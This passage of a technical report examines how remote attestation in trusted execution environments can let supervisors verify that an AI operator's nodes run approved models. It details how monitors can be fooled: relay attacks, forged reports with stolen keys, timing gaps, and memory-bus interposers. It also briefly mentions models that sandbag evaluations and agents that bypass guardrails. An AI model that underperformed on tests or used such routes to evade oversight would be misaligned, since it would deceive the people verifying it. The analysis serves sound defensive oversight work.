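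Generating answers and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer in a TEE than outside one. The paper gives the average as 34%, although its four measurements average about 30%. Signing added roughly 100 milliseconds, and checking the signature took 5 milliseconds. The hourly price was 18.5 times as high, at \$0.192 against \$0.0104, mostly because the enclave needs a machine with much more memory. The increase would be smaller for a developer who already rents a large machine.

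The paper warns against treating the proof as proof of safety. One of the two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test. Because the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can study it and craft an agent whose misleading answers pass. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent might bypass the guardrail.

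Two implementation details limit the result further. The wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside company's interface, so the measurement covers the calling code but not the filter model itself. In the Telegram demonstration, the signed hash left out the user's question, so a developer could present a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another.

### Attested safety evaluations

*Attestable Audits* also reports a prototype of its scheme for tying a safety score to a model's hash, again on Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs. The prototype tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, summarisation and toxic answers, using 500 prompts for each.

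| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model in an enclave | \$5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model on an ordinary CPU | \$2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Full-precision model on a GPU | \$0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from running the language model on a CPU instead of a GPU. The researchers expected confidential GPUs to reduce it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) confirms that the one-GPU limit they mention no longer applies.

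The hash matters because the 51.4% in the accuracy column is the compressed model's score, and a supervisor who finds the full-precision model on a node cannot assume that it would score the same. *Attestable Audits* also cites research on models that deliberately underperform in tests, and a TEE would still sign the scores they get.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a commercial model. Evaluators want to hide their test prompts from the model's owner, who might train on them, while the owner wants to hide the weights. In the pilot, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, inside a protected environment with one NVIDIA H100. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second private set of prompts. The researchers, many of whom work at Google,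 believe the pilot is the first such test of one organisation's closed benchmark on another's frontier-class model.

A signed hash was not enough for this purpose, because an administrator could log in remotely and change the code afterwards, and a program that neither side could inspect might copy the prompts out. Trask and colleagues therefore disable remote access and build everything above the processor's firmware reproducibly from public source code. Each party checks the measurements before uploading anything. Either party may hide parts of its own code, but those parts can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

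The paper gives the computing overhead as less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. Schambach and colleagues measured a much higher overhead on an H200.

Both sides' secrecy depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not colluding. In the pilot, the model's owner and the cloud provider were both part of Google. The evaluators were hiding their prompts from the company whose servers processed them, so they relied on the hardware's protection more than they would have with a neutral provider.

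## How node status reaches supervisors in real time

A supervisor can use the measurements of a node's boot, model and programs only after a verifier has checked them and sent a result. The MITRE draft by Spina and colleagues covers how the node's separate results are combined into a single verdict and sent to the organisation relying on it. MITRE (2026) released the draft for review on 16 July 2026, with comments due by 31 August according to the project's web page, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*. Two companies that sell related products, Fr0ntierX and Invary, helped write the draft. MITRE's *Threat Model* (2026), an annex to the draft, leaves testing the defences on working software to future work, so the default settings below are proposals without test results.

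### From separate checks to one verdict

The draft sorts evidence into three layers. A component called the appraiser, which does a verifier's job, gives a verdict on each part:

| Part of the node | Possible verdicts | When the node collects the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: TEE, firmware and boot chain | PASS or FAIL | Mainly at boot |
| Layer 1: GPUs | PASS, FAIL or N/A | Depends on the deployment |
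| Layer 2: kernel, containers and model files | PASS or FAIL | Mainly at boot and when containers start or stop |
| Layer 3: kernel memory | PASS, ALERT or FAIL | Every 60 seconds by default |
| Layer 3: processes and network connections | PASS, ALERT or FAIL | Every 60 seconds by default |

A fixed rule combines them into the overall verdict $V$:

$$V = \begin{cases} \text{FAIL} & \text{if any active part fails} \\ \text{ALERT} & \text{if none fails and at least one gives an alert} \\ \text{PASS} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

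One failing GPU out of eight is therefore enough to fail the example node.

ALERT mode is meant for a learning period. The monitoring software logs unusual behaviour without withdrawing trust, so that the operator can adjust the list of what counts as normal. Software left in this mode permanently would never produce a FAIL, so the supervisor should set an end date.

The operator can't change the combining rule, but has a lot of influence over its inputs. Under the draft, chip makers and the cloud provider inform the policy for layer 1, and the platform's vendor and the party that runs the application both inform the policy for layer 2. The party that runs the application, which is the operator in the example, alone sets the policy for layer 3. If the operator puts an unapproved server on the list of permitted addresses, the result will be a PASS even while the node sends data to that server.

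The draft also lets the operator activate layer 1 alone, layers 1 and 2, or all three. An inactive layer counts as N/A, which never lowers the verdict, so a node with only layer 1 active can pass even though nobody has measured its model. Spina and colleagues require the node to disclose which layers are active, and a supervisor can't interpret a PASS without that list.

### The signed event and its counter

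A component called the publisher sends each verdict to the supervisor as a signed event. With $sk_P$ for the publisher's private key, the signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_P,\; \text{node} \,\|\, \text{status} \,\|\, \text{counter} \,\|\, \text{time})$$

The counter rises with each event, and the supervisor's software rejects any event whose counter is not higher than the last one it accepted. If an intruder breaks into the example node after event 30,240, a PASS, and resends event 30,239, the software rejects it because its counter is too low. If the counter rises by exactly one each time, receiving event 30,242 right after 30,240 also shows that event 30,241 never arrived, and it may have been a FAIL.

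A reboot resets the counter. The supervisor must then stop trusting the node until it passes a complete new check. The publisher also creates a new signing key when it restarts, so old events with high counter values don't verify in the new session. The supervisor can recognise the new key because its hash is in the node's attestation evidence.

The signature does not cover the separate verdicts, the list of active layers, or the version of the reference values, so someone who relays the event could change them. A supervisor should ask for a signature over the whole message. The publisher also holds the signing key, and the word PASS in the event carries only the publisher's signature, so a dishonest publisher could sign a false PASS. Spina and colleagues argue that such a publisher cannot forge evidence because it lacks the TEE's own keys, but this protects the processor's report, not the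 PASS verdict. The supervisor's software therefore has to check the underlying report as well as the event.

The draft also puts the appraiser inside the node's TEE or next to it, because a check of kernel memory may examine gigabytes of data, which would be impractical to send out every minute and would reveal what the operator runs. The appraiser can be a container beside the workload or a service at a higher privilege level. The supervisor should insist on the service, because containers on one machine share a kernel, and anyone who controls that kernel can alter the verdict of an appraiser running in a container.

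Keylime runs its verifier outside the node, so a compromised node never computes its own verdict, although this reveals more about the operator's software to the verifier. Sokolov describes Keylime as continuously checking signed TPM quotes against reference values. In the 2019 test described earlier, it detected an unlisted script in under one second, much faster than a 60-second interval would allow. But Keylime depends on what the TPM and the kernel's measurement log record, and an attack through a memory flaw may leave no trace in either.

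A supervisor can combine the two designs. Quotes, TEE reports and boot logs are small enough to send to an outside verifier, so only the memory checks need an appraiser inside the node.

### On-demand checks and the public log

The draft also gives the supervisor two ways to ask for a node's status between regular reports. A status query can include a nonce, which the publisher signs with its answer. This proves that the answer is new, but the verdict in it may come from the last regular check. An on-demand check makes the node collect and appraise new evidence immediately. A supervisor who has just heard about an attack on a particular kernel version needs the on-demand check.

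Spina and colleagues also propose copying the verdicts to a public append-only log. If the publisher reports PASS to the supervisor and the log contains FAIL, anyone can prove that the publisher lied. The log is less useful if the publisher makes the entries itself, because the publisher can then put the same false verdict in both places. The log would still expose an operator who shows a regulator one verdict and the company's own safety team another, if somebody compares the entries.

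### How old a green status can be

With the default interval of 60 seconds, the draft recommends a limit on silence of twice that, or 120 seconds. Suppose the example node collects evidence at 12:00:00 and every message takes five seconds to reach the supervisor's screen. At 12:00:01, an intruder alters the kernel. How long the screen stays green depends on what the intruder does about the reports:

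| What the intruder does | When the status changes | Time on green after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the reports alone, and the next check detects the change | 12:01:05 | 64 seconds |
| Blocks all reports, with the limit counted from the last arrival | 12:02:05 | 124 seconds |
| Blocks all reports, with the limit counted from the last evidence | 12:02:00 | 119 seconds |
| Stops new evidence, lets a keep-alive message out at 12:01:59, then blocks everything | 12:04:04 | 243 seconds |

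The last case is possible because the draft has two timers. The publisher declares a FAIL if the node stops supplying evidence, and the supervisor's software withdraws trust if the publisher goes silent. A keep-alive message, which shows only that the publisher is running, can restart the supervisor's timer just before the publisher's own timer runs out. The supervisor can prevent this by measuring its timeout from the time of the latest evidence, regardless of other messages. The signed event then needs to include that time.

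A node that stops reporting has to count as failed because, as MITRE acknowledges in the threat model, no cryptographic method can force a compromised publisher to report a breach. Otherwise, an intruder could hide indefinitely by unplugging a cable or blocking one address. Turning a silent node's status red limits the time gained this way to about two minutes, but it also makes an ordinary network fault look the same as an attack.

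The 120-second limit also means that a single lost report can trigger a false alarm. If the report due at 60 seconds is lost, the next one leaves the node at 120 seconds, and even a slight delay will set off the alarm. A limit of 130 seconds would tolerate one lost report but give an intruder ten more seconds before the alarm.

These figures apply only to the runtime layer. A PASS that arrived a few seconds ago may include a firmware verdict from three weeks ago, because the node collects most evidence for layers 1 and 2 at boot or when software is deployed. If each report included a new TPM quote, the restart counters in it would at least show whether the node had rebooted since that verdict.

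Even a check that runs every 60 seconds can miss a short attack. An intruder who knows when the kernel's function table is checked could restore the table a second beforehand and alter it again afterwards. On-demand checks at unpredictable times make this harder. The kernel's measurement log also helps, because an entry made between two checks is still there at the next one.

### Ten thousand nodes reporting every minute

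Suppose an operator has 10,000 nodes. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the supervisor receives

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}440 = 14.4 \text{ million reports a day,}$$

or about 167 a second. If one report in a million wrongly says FAIL, that makes about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year. If intruders really compromised one node a year, staff would have to find that one alarm among the 5,000.

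If nodes checked each of the operator's 80,000 GPUs every minute with the same error rate, they would raise another 115 false alarms a day. That is one reason to check GPUs less often than kernel memory.

Repeating a failed check removes many of these alarms. If spurious failures were independent, two in a row would happen once in a trillion checks, or about once every 190 years for this fleet. In practice, many failures have a lasting cause, such as a wrong reference value after an update. These will recur on the second check, but someone has to correct the cause anyway.

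The supervisor should keep a FAIL on record even if the second check returns a PASS, because an intruder may have restored the kernel in between. It can then look for nodes that fail repeatedly. With 14.4 random false alarms a day, about nine of the 10,000 nodes would fail twice in a 30-day month by chance. At least one node would fail three times by chance in only about one month in eight, so a node with three failures warrants an inspection.

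Lost messages also trigger alarms. If the network loses one report in 100,000, it loses 144 a day. With the 130-second limit, an alarm requires two losses in a row, which would happen about once every two years if losses were independent. Often they aren't, because a broken switch can silence a whole rack. The supervisor's software should therefore group silent nodes by rack and network link, so that staff see one fault instead of 40.

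### The IETF draft's result tiers

A supervisor of several operators may receive verdicts from different verifiers, and PASS may not mean the same thing to each of them. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), an IETF working draft, proposes a common format. Spina and colleagues plan to align their results with it.

Under this format, a verifier can make up to eight claims about a machine, covering its identity, hardware, configuration, executables, files, memory protection, storage protection and outside data. Each claim is a whole number from −128 to 127 that belongs to one of four tiers: Affirming, Warning, Contraindicated (untrustworthy in that respect) or None. If several values apply to a claim, the verifier has to report one from the worst tier.

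The numbers can record distinctions that a PASS leaves out. For executables, 2 means that the machine has loaded only approved software during and after boot, while 3 covers only the boot. Both values are Affirming, but a supervisor who wants evidence about Tuesday's model swap, which was made without a reboot, should require a 2.

The tiers don't map neatly onto PASS, ALERT and FAIL, or onto the terms that Sokolov proposes for reviewers who are not specialists:

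| State of the node | MITRE draft | IETF draft | Sokolov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh evidence, and everything matches | PASS | Affirming | Attested |
| Genuine processor, but firmware below the minimum version | FAIL | Warning, if the flaws are known | Contested |
| A program that the verifier does not recognise | FAIL | Warning | Contested |
| Evidence that the verifier cannot interpret | No separate verdict | None | No term |
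| Evidence older than the limit | FAIL | Not a tier | Expired |

The most important difference, in the third row, is that Voit and colleagues put unrecognised executables in the Warning tier, so a supervisor who keeps nodes with warnings in service could be accepting an unreviewed program. Their draft also doesn't define how a verifier's claims expire, so the supervisor has to set a time limit separately.

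Sokolov's distinction between Contested and Expired is useful on a supervisor's screen. A node in either state should lose its trusted status, but a contested node has produced evidence of a discrepancy, while an expired node may only have lost its connection.

### Who issued the verdict

Spina and colleagues distinguish three types of trust anchor by who stands between the chip and the person relying on the evidence:

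| Type | Who stands in between | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: silicon-rooted | Nobody, since the certificate chain ends at the chip maker's root key | An AMD report that the supervisor's own verifier checks |
| B: provider-mediated | The cloud provider, through its certificate or its verification service | A token from Google Cloud Attestation |
| C: vendor-service-mediated | An online service run by the chip maker | A token from NVIDIA's attestation service |

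They leave each organisation to decide which types to accept. According to MITRE, a compromised or coerced verification service could issue a valid token for the wrong machine, approve evidence that should fail, or withhold tokens.

If the operator owns the cloud, a Type B verdict is the operator's own signed statement about its node, and it could be false without anyone compromising or coercing the service. A supervisor who accepted it would be taking the operator's word, so there is good reason to refuse it. If an AI company rents its nodes from an unrelated cloud provider, the same type of verdict is independent of the company and can be valuable evidence.

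Another annex, MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), classifies verification by the customer on its own premises as Type A because no outside service is involved. When that customer is the operator under supervision, the verdict comes from the operator's own verifier, even if the evidence has a valid certificate chain. The supervisor therefore needs to know who ran the verifier as well as the trust anchor's type.

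Requiring Type A for every component can also let unchecked hardware pass. MITRE reports that managed cloud services don't yet offer a Type A path for GPUs. If a supervisor accepts only Type A, the result from NVIDIA's service counts as N/A, which does not lower the overall verdict. A node with eight unchecked GPUs could therefore still receive a PASS. The draft lets an organisation accept Type A for the CPU and a particular Type C service for the GPUs, which suits the example node better. The supervisor should also count a missing GPU result as a failure.

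### What the status display should show

One green light per node would hide most of these distinctions. For the example node, three weeks after its last boot, a supervisor's screen could show the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Node 417, with the TPM key on record |
| Boot measurements | PCRs 0, 4, 7, 8 and 9 match reference version 12, which the outside reviewer approved on 3 September |
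| CPU TEE | Verified, debugging off, firmware above the minimum |
| GPUs | 8 of 8 passed, with 8 different identifiers |
| Model and containers | All digests match reference version 12 |
| Runtime | ALERT: connection to an unlisted address |
| Age of evidence | Runtime 40 seconds, GPUs 6 hours, boot 21 days |
| Verifier | Boot and CPU: supervisor's own. GPUs: NVIDIA's service. Runtime: appraiser on the node |
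| Trust anchors | CPU Type A, GPUs Type C |
| Last event | Number 30,240, no gaps |
| Overall | ALERT |

The display should show the version of the reference list, because a node can match an old list that still includes a kernel with a known flaw. It should also name the registers the verifier compared. NVIDIA's Infra Controller, for example, can give a machine the status "Measured" after comparing only four registers.

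The displayed age of a node's status has to keep rising even when no new data arrive. If the display updates the age only when a message arrives, a broken connection will leave "40 seconds" and a green light on the screen until the connection is restored.

For the whole fleet, the most important number is how many nodes should be reporting. The summary could read:

| Status | Nodes |
|---|---|
| PASS | 9,980 |
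| ALERT | 9 |
| FAIL | 4 |
| Expected but not reporting | 5 |
| In maintenance that the supervisor agreed to | 2 |
| Total expected | 10,000 |

A display that counted only reporting nodes would show 9,993 and give no sign that seven were missing. The expected total has to come from the supervisor's record of enrolled keys, because an operator who supplied a new list every day could remove a failing node from it. Maintenance status also needs a start and an end time, or the operator could leave a node in maintenance indefinitely. These measures do not reveal a server that the operator never enrolled.

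### What may stay hidden from the supervisor

Spina and colleagues describe what the cloud provider, the customer who rents the machines, the party that runs the application, and the end user may each see. They do not include an outside supervisor. The closest match is the end user, who gets a summary of the firmware version and overall status, but no container digests or kernel results. A supervisor needs more than that to decide whether a node runs the approved model. The party that runs the application sees nearly everything, but in the example that party is the operator.

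An operator has legitimate reasons to withhold some data. Kernel memory and lists of running programs can reveal trade secrets, and customers' prompts don't concern the supervisor. But Voit and colleagues warn that hiding evidence can reduce the value of the resulting verdict, and their draft doesn't require a verifier to prove how it reached its claims.

The supervisor doesn't need most of the raw data if the rules behind the verdict can be inspected. These include the reference values, the lists of permitted programs and addresses, and the parts of the system that the monitoring doesn't cover. Altered rules could make an honest appraiser sign a false PASS, so Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of the appraiser's settings in the evidence. The hash is useful only if the supervisor, or a reviewer the supervisor trusts, has read those settings.

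When a check fails, the supervisor needs more information. The operator could agree in advance to give the raw evidence from every failed check, and from a small random sample of passed ones, to an independent verifier bound by a duty of confidentiality. This would give the supervisor some way to detect an appraiser that passes everything.

### What should follow a failure

The IETF's RFC 9334 lists several possible responses to a machine that cannot prove it is in a good state: reduced access, removal from service, or a request for repair. Under the stricter draft by Spina and colleagues, a FAIL immediately ends trust in the node and cancels any earlier statement that it complied with a standard. The key service stops releasing keys, and the node gets no new credentials for talking to other services. The draft suggests that such credentials last at most two to three times the checking interval,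 so at the default interval an old one expires within three minutes.

Losing its keys stops a node only if the software has to fetch a key again, although according to the draft a node without its keys is effectively inert. The example node already has the decrypted weights in memory, so it can keep answering users. Someone also has to stop sending it requests, and an outside supervisor usually can't do that alone because the operator controls the network. The supervisor and the operator should agree before any failure on who stops the traffic and how quickly.

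A sensible order for a single failed node would be:

1. The key service withholds new keys, and the operator stops new requests to the node.
2. The supervisor orders an on-demand check to see whether the failure was spurious.
3. If the node fails again, the operator sends the logs and the failed evidence to the independent verifier.
4. The operator reinstalls the node from the approved image instead of repairing it in place.
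5. The node passes a complete check before it receives keys again.

Step 3 must come before step 4. Spina and colleagues recommend full redeployment, but a confidential VM loses its memory when it stops, which may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

For an ALERT, the supervisor can instead leave the node in service, ask the operator about the unlisted address and set a deadline for the answer. The draft also calls for human involvement in recovery, depending on how severe the failure is.

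If thousands of nodes fail at once, the automatic response can do more damage than the fault. For example, if the verification service broke down, no node could get a fresh verdict, and all 10,000 nodes would lose their keys two minutes later. MITRE suggests a fallback in which a Type A path takes over from a failed provider service. The supervisor could also let the nodes continue for a short fixed period, during which the operator may not change any software. An operator who runs the verification service could fake a breakdown to change something unobserved. When the service returns, each node should therefore be checked completely, and the supervisor should compare the node's TPM restart counters and measurement logs with the last values recorded before the breakdown.

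## When the operator holds the hardware or relays the evidence

A verdict on a node depends on the processor protecting both the contents of the confidential VM's memory and the key that signs reports about the VM. Since late 2025, researchers have extracted both from server processors, mostly by attaching a device to the server's memory. The operator of the example node can usually open the server and try the same. The operator could also leave the hardware alone and answer the supervisor with genuine evidence from another machine.

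### Why oversight is harder than cloud privacy

Memory encryption protects a cloud provider's customers if, for example, a thief removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. But Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude attacks in which someone inserts a device between the processor and the memory of a running server (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., *Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

Many cloud customers can accept that exclusion. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

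If a supervised operator wants to hide an unreviewed model, it needs a false verdict, and outsiders have little chance of seeing what happens in its server rooms. In their threat model, Spina and colleagues leave protection against physical tampering to the cloud provider. If the operator owns the cloud, the party under supervision is responsible for protecting the hardware that produces the evidence.

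A separate TPM doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can reach its wires as easily as they can reach the memory. Rezabek and colleagues, whose method depends on a TPM, assume that nobody physically tampers with it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds that some attacks on TPMs, such as TPM-Fail from 2020, need no physical access.

### What the memory-bus attacks broke

Current server processors encrypt TEE memory deterministically. With a key $k$, a memory address $a$ and data $m$, the processor writes

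$$C = E_k(a, m)$$

This calculation has no input that changes with every write, so the same data at the same address always give the same $C$. Someone who sees the encrypted traffic can tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes use this to work out a secret without learning $k$.

Intel's older TEE for PCs varied the encryption at every write and resisted this kind of attack. Sakurai reports that Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how TEEs moved from PC hardware to whole virtual machines on server processors, with significant changes to the design.

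Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and its memory modules:

| Attack | What the interposer does | Intel platforms affected |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Reads encrypted data and matches repeated values to their contents | 3rd Gen Xeon with DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | Makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory | 3rd Gen Xeon with DDR4 memory |
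| TEE.fail | Extends WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory | 4th and 5th Gen Xeon, and Xeon 6 |

TEE.fail also works against AMD's SEV-SNP, even with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. That feature is meant to stop the host from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but the interposer reads the same data from the memory bus. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of the equipment at under \$1,000, far less than the price of a server with eight GPUs.

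Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel (2025) stated that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. Both replies are consistent with what the companies had promised customers. But a supervisor who needs protection from the server's owner can't rely on a software update, because a real fix requires new memory encryption hardware.

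On Intel machines, the keys that authenticate a TDX quote belong to protected programs that use SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs. These programs keep their secrets in main memory, so an attack on SGX can expose the keys. On AMD machines, the signing key belongs to the Secure Processor, so reading a VM's memory does not directly reveal it. That memory may still hold the private key for the VM's network connections and, on some systems, the attestation key of its vTPM.

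*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. They first gained control of the chip's Secure Processor, then exploited a flaw in the access controls around its permanent secrets. Because the attack used only software, guarding the building would not have prevented it.

The attacks also undermine evidence about GPUs. According to SecurityWeek, attackers can use keys extracted with TEE.fail to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. If the CPU report is forged, no reliable evidence links a GPU to the node, so the operator can submit a genuine report from an uncompromised GPU in another building.

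### What a leaked key does to later verdicts

An operator with a stolen attestation key can forge a report without running a confidential VM. The operator fills in the approved launch measurement, disabled debugging, recent firmware and the supervisor's nonce, then signs the report with the key. The report passes every check the verifier makes on it because the manufacturer certified the key. Since the verifier can't distinguish forged reports from honest ones, every verdict that depends on the key is worthless from the day of the theft, and the supervisor may never learn the date.

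The extent of the damage depends on the supervisor's records. If the verifier accepts any genuine AMD or Intel chip, the operator can buy an old server, extract its key and use it to vouch for any number of nodes that don't exist. A verifier that accepts only enrolled chips can reject that key because, as Sakurai explains, the manufacturer's certificates tie each key to its chip's identifier. The verifier can also detect when two nodes use the same identifier. But enrolment doesn't help if the operator extracts the key from the enrolled node.

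Revocation is the usual remedy for a stolen key. Someone reports the theft to the manufacturer, which adds the key's certificate to a signed list of revoked certificates. Each verifier downloads the list and rejects any attestation report that depends on a certificate on it. But an operator who took the key from its own server won't report the theft. Even when someone does report it, the manufacturer may take some time to update the list.

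Sakurai therefore proposes that the organisation responsible for the machines keep a second list, which it can update immediately. In AI oversight, the supervisor should keep that list. The verifier then rejects a suspect chip by its identifier, without waiting for the manufacturer to agree that anything is wrong.

New firmware brings a new attestation key, so requiring the latest version can also limit the harm from a leaked key. That works well against an outsider who had access once, but an operator who still has the server and the interposer can extract the new key too. On EPYC Milan, the attacker may not need to repeat the attack, because the chip derives the keys for all its firmware versions from the same secret.

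### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

An operator can also cheat without tampering with the hardware or keys. Suppose the operator runs the approved stack on machine A and an unreviewed model on machine B. The supervisor opens an encrypted connection to B and sends test questions. B passes the supervisor's nonce to A, returns A's genuine evidence and answers the questions with the unreviewed model. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described this kind of relay attack, in which an attacker who controls two machines passes off the properties of one as those of the other.

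The obvious defence is to include something about the connection in the signed evidence. The connection normally uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity. Many systems send the attestation evidence during the handshake, so the client can reject a bad server before sending it anything.

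In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) analysed seven ways of doing this and found that none prevented relaying. They used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The list of users below comes from their slides and from *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a working draft submitted to the IETF.

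| Value in the evidence | Systems or specifications that used it |
|---|---|
| 1. The client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, in an earlier version |
| 2. The client's attestation nonce | None listed |
| 3. The early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | None listed |
| 4. The server's public key | None listed |
| 5. Values 2 and 3 | None listed |
| 6. Values 2 and 4 | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project and Meta's updated specification |
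| 7. Values 2, 3 and 4 | An IETF draft that its authors have withdrawn |

The researchers state the goal as a condition on each piece of evidence $e$. If the client accepts $e$ on a connection with secret $x$, and the server produced $e$ on a connection with secret $y$, the two connections must be the same one:

$$\text{Client}(e, x) \wedge \text{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

Sardar and colleagues tested whether evidence sent during the handshake can be tied to each of three secrets that arise one after another. The first is the initial shared secret, the second protects the client's part of the handshake, and the third encrypts the questions and answers that follow. They conclude that the evidence can be tied to the second at most, but a supervisor cares about the third.

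This is because the third secret depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one, but the server sends its evidence before that last message. At that point the server has not yet proved its identity either, so the evidence is attached to a party the client doesn't know.

Some of the seven methods are easier to defeat than others. If the evidence contains only a nonce, machine B only has to forward the nonce to A, as in the example. If it contains the server's public key, B also needs the matching private key to complete the handshake. According to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026), an entry on the flaw in Cocos AI, the attacker must first extract the temporary TLS key from the protected machine.

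Researchers disagree about how much that condition protects in practice. Sakurai argues that if the software has no bugs and the TEE has no flaws, the private key leaks only through a physical attack. A well-guarded building would then be enough to stop the relay. Sardar and colleagues in effect reply that keys also leak through bugs in the code, and that in some systems another party supplies the key at runtime and so has a copy. Their draft adds weak random numbers as a cause. Some AMD Zen 5 processors, for example, could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The disagreement matters less for AI oversight than it seems, because the operator may have both physical access and control over how the node gets its keys.

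The draft gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compares it with lower scores for attacks on processors, and concludes that these connections are currently among the least secure parts of confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for that ranking. TEE.fail has no score, and both manufacturers had declared such attacks out of scope. An operator can do more with an extracted attestation key than with one connection's TLS key.

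Companies have nevertheless acted on the finding. The researchers reported it to the first vendor in October 2025, and the public vulnerability entry followed in March 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project closed its vulnerable code in July 2026, and Privasys replaced its version in September. According to the draft, Contrast and Meta's service remained vulnerable.

A related attack diverts a client to a different server without any false claim about software. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that some protocols allow this because they replace the usual check of a server's identity with attestation. If the other server runs the same approved software, Sakurai regards the diversion as a threat only when someone can physically attack the machine. Diversion also matters to a supervisor because an operator could redirect every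 check of a failing node to a healthy one.

### What attested transport binding still achieves

The repair is to attest after the handshake, when both sides share the third secret. Each side derives a value $z$ from it, and the node puts a hash of $z$ and the supervisor's nonce $n$ in the report data:

$$\text{REPORT\_DATA} = H(n \,\|\, z)$$

In the example, the supervisor's connection to B and B's connection to A have different values of $z$, so A's evidence contains the wrong hash. B could ask A to sign the right one, but approved software on A signs only values from its own connections. Spina and colleagues describe attestation after the handshake as proven secure against relaying.

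*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different fix that requires no changes to an existing service's application or TLS software. The system attests that the server's temporary contribution to the key exchange came from inside the protected VM, and blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

Attested transport binding is Spina and colleagues' term for the general property that the machine that produced the evidence is the one at the other end of the encrypted connection. Their draft requires the evidence to be fresh and to commit to the connection's public key, and the client must reject a mismatch. They argue that the public key is enough because only the holder of the private key can complete the handshake. Sardar and colleagues show that this argument depends heavily on the TEE alone holding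 the private key. The MITRE draft still permits attestation during the handshake, but operators must disclose that they use it and explain how they prevent relaying. A supervisor can be stricter and accept only evidence produced after the handshake.

Ordinary network equipment can break the binding without an attack. Large services often put a load balancer in front of their nodes, and many load balancers decrypt each request to decide where to send it. The supervisor's connection then ends at the load balancer instead of at the node. A simpler type of load balancer forwards the connection without decrypting it, which preserves the binding. Spina and colleagues consider this type acceptable for many AI inference services. Where it isn't suitable, the supervisor and the node can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first.

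TLS lets a client resume a connection without a full handshake, but the client may then be relying on evidence from the original connection. Spina and colleagues suggest allowing resumption for no longer than the interval between attestation reports.

With these precautions, a supervisor who sends private test questions to the node knows that approved software inside the TEE receives them and returns the answers. Neither the host's software nor an intruder on the network can impersonate the approved software. However, an operator with a stolen attestation key can impersonate it by signing a report with the right $z$ for machine B.

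### Data Center Execution Assurance

Encryption does not keep out someone with an interposer, so several proposals aim to prove that the server is somewhere such a person can't reach. Rezabek and colleagues propose one such method, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It combines the processor's report, through which the chip maker vouches for the processor, with TPM evidence that the company running the data centre certifies to vouch for the server's location.

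In the simpler version, the confidential VM runs on a provider's ordinary cloud service. The VM gets a TDX quote and a quote from the provider's vTPM, and the verifier compares their measurements of the same boot. PCR 0 corresponds to MRTD, PCRs 1 and 7 to RTMR0, PCRs 2 to 5 to RTMR1, and PCRs 8 to 15 to RTMR2. The values may not match directly, so a program in the VM may have to recalculate them from the event log. If an attacker uses a vTPM quote from a cloud machine running different software, the comparison fails.

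Matching measurements show that the same software booted, but not that it booted on the same machine. An operator could run the approved image in its own building and rent a cloud VM that runs an identical image. Rezabek and colleagues don't count relaying as a threat in this version because they trust the provider to run the host and the vTPM correctly. They concede that the guarantee depends on the provider's integrity.

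The second version is for a rented physical server on which the customer installs the host's software, and it has a stronger link:

1. At startup, an Intel feature called TXT measures the host's software, including the vTPM program, into PCRs 17 and 18 of the server's physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM releases the vTPM's attestation key only if those PCRs have the approved values.
3. The confidential VM puts a hash of that key's public half in its TDX quote.
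4. The verifier checks the quotes, the hash and the data centre's certificate for the physical TPM.

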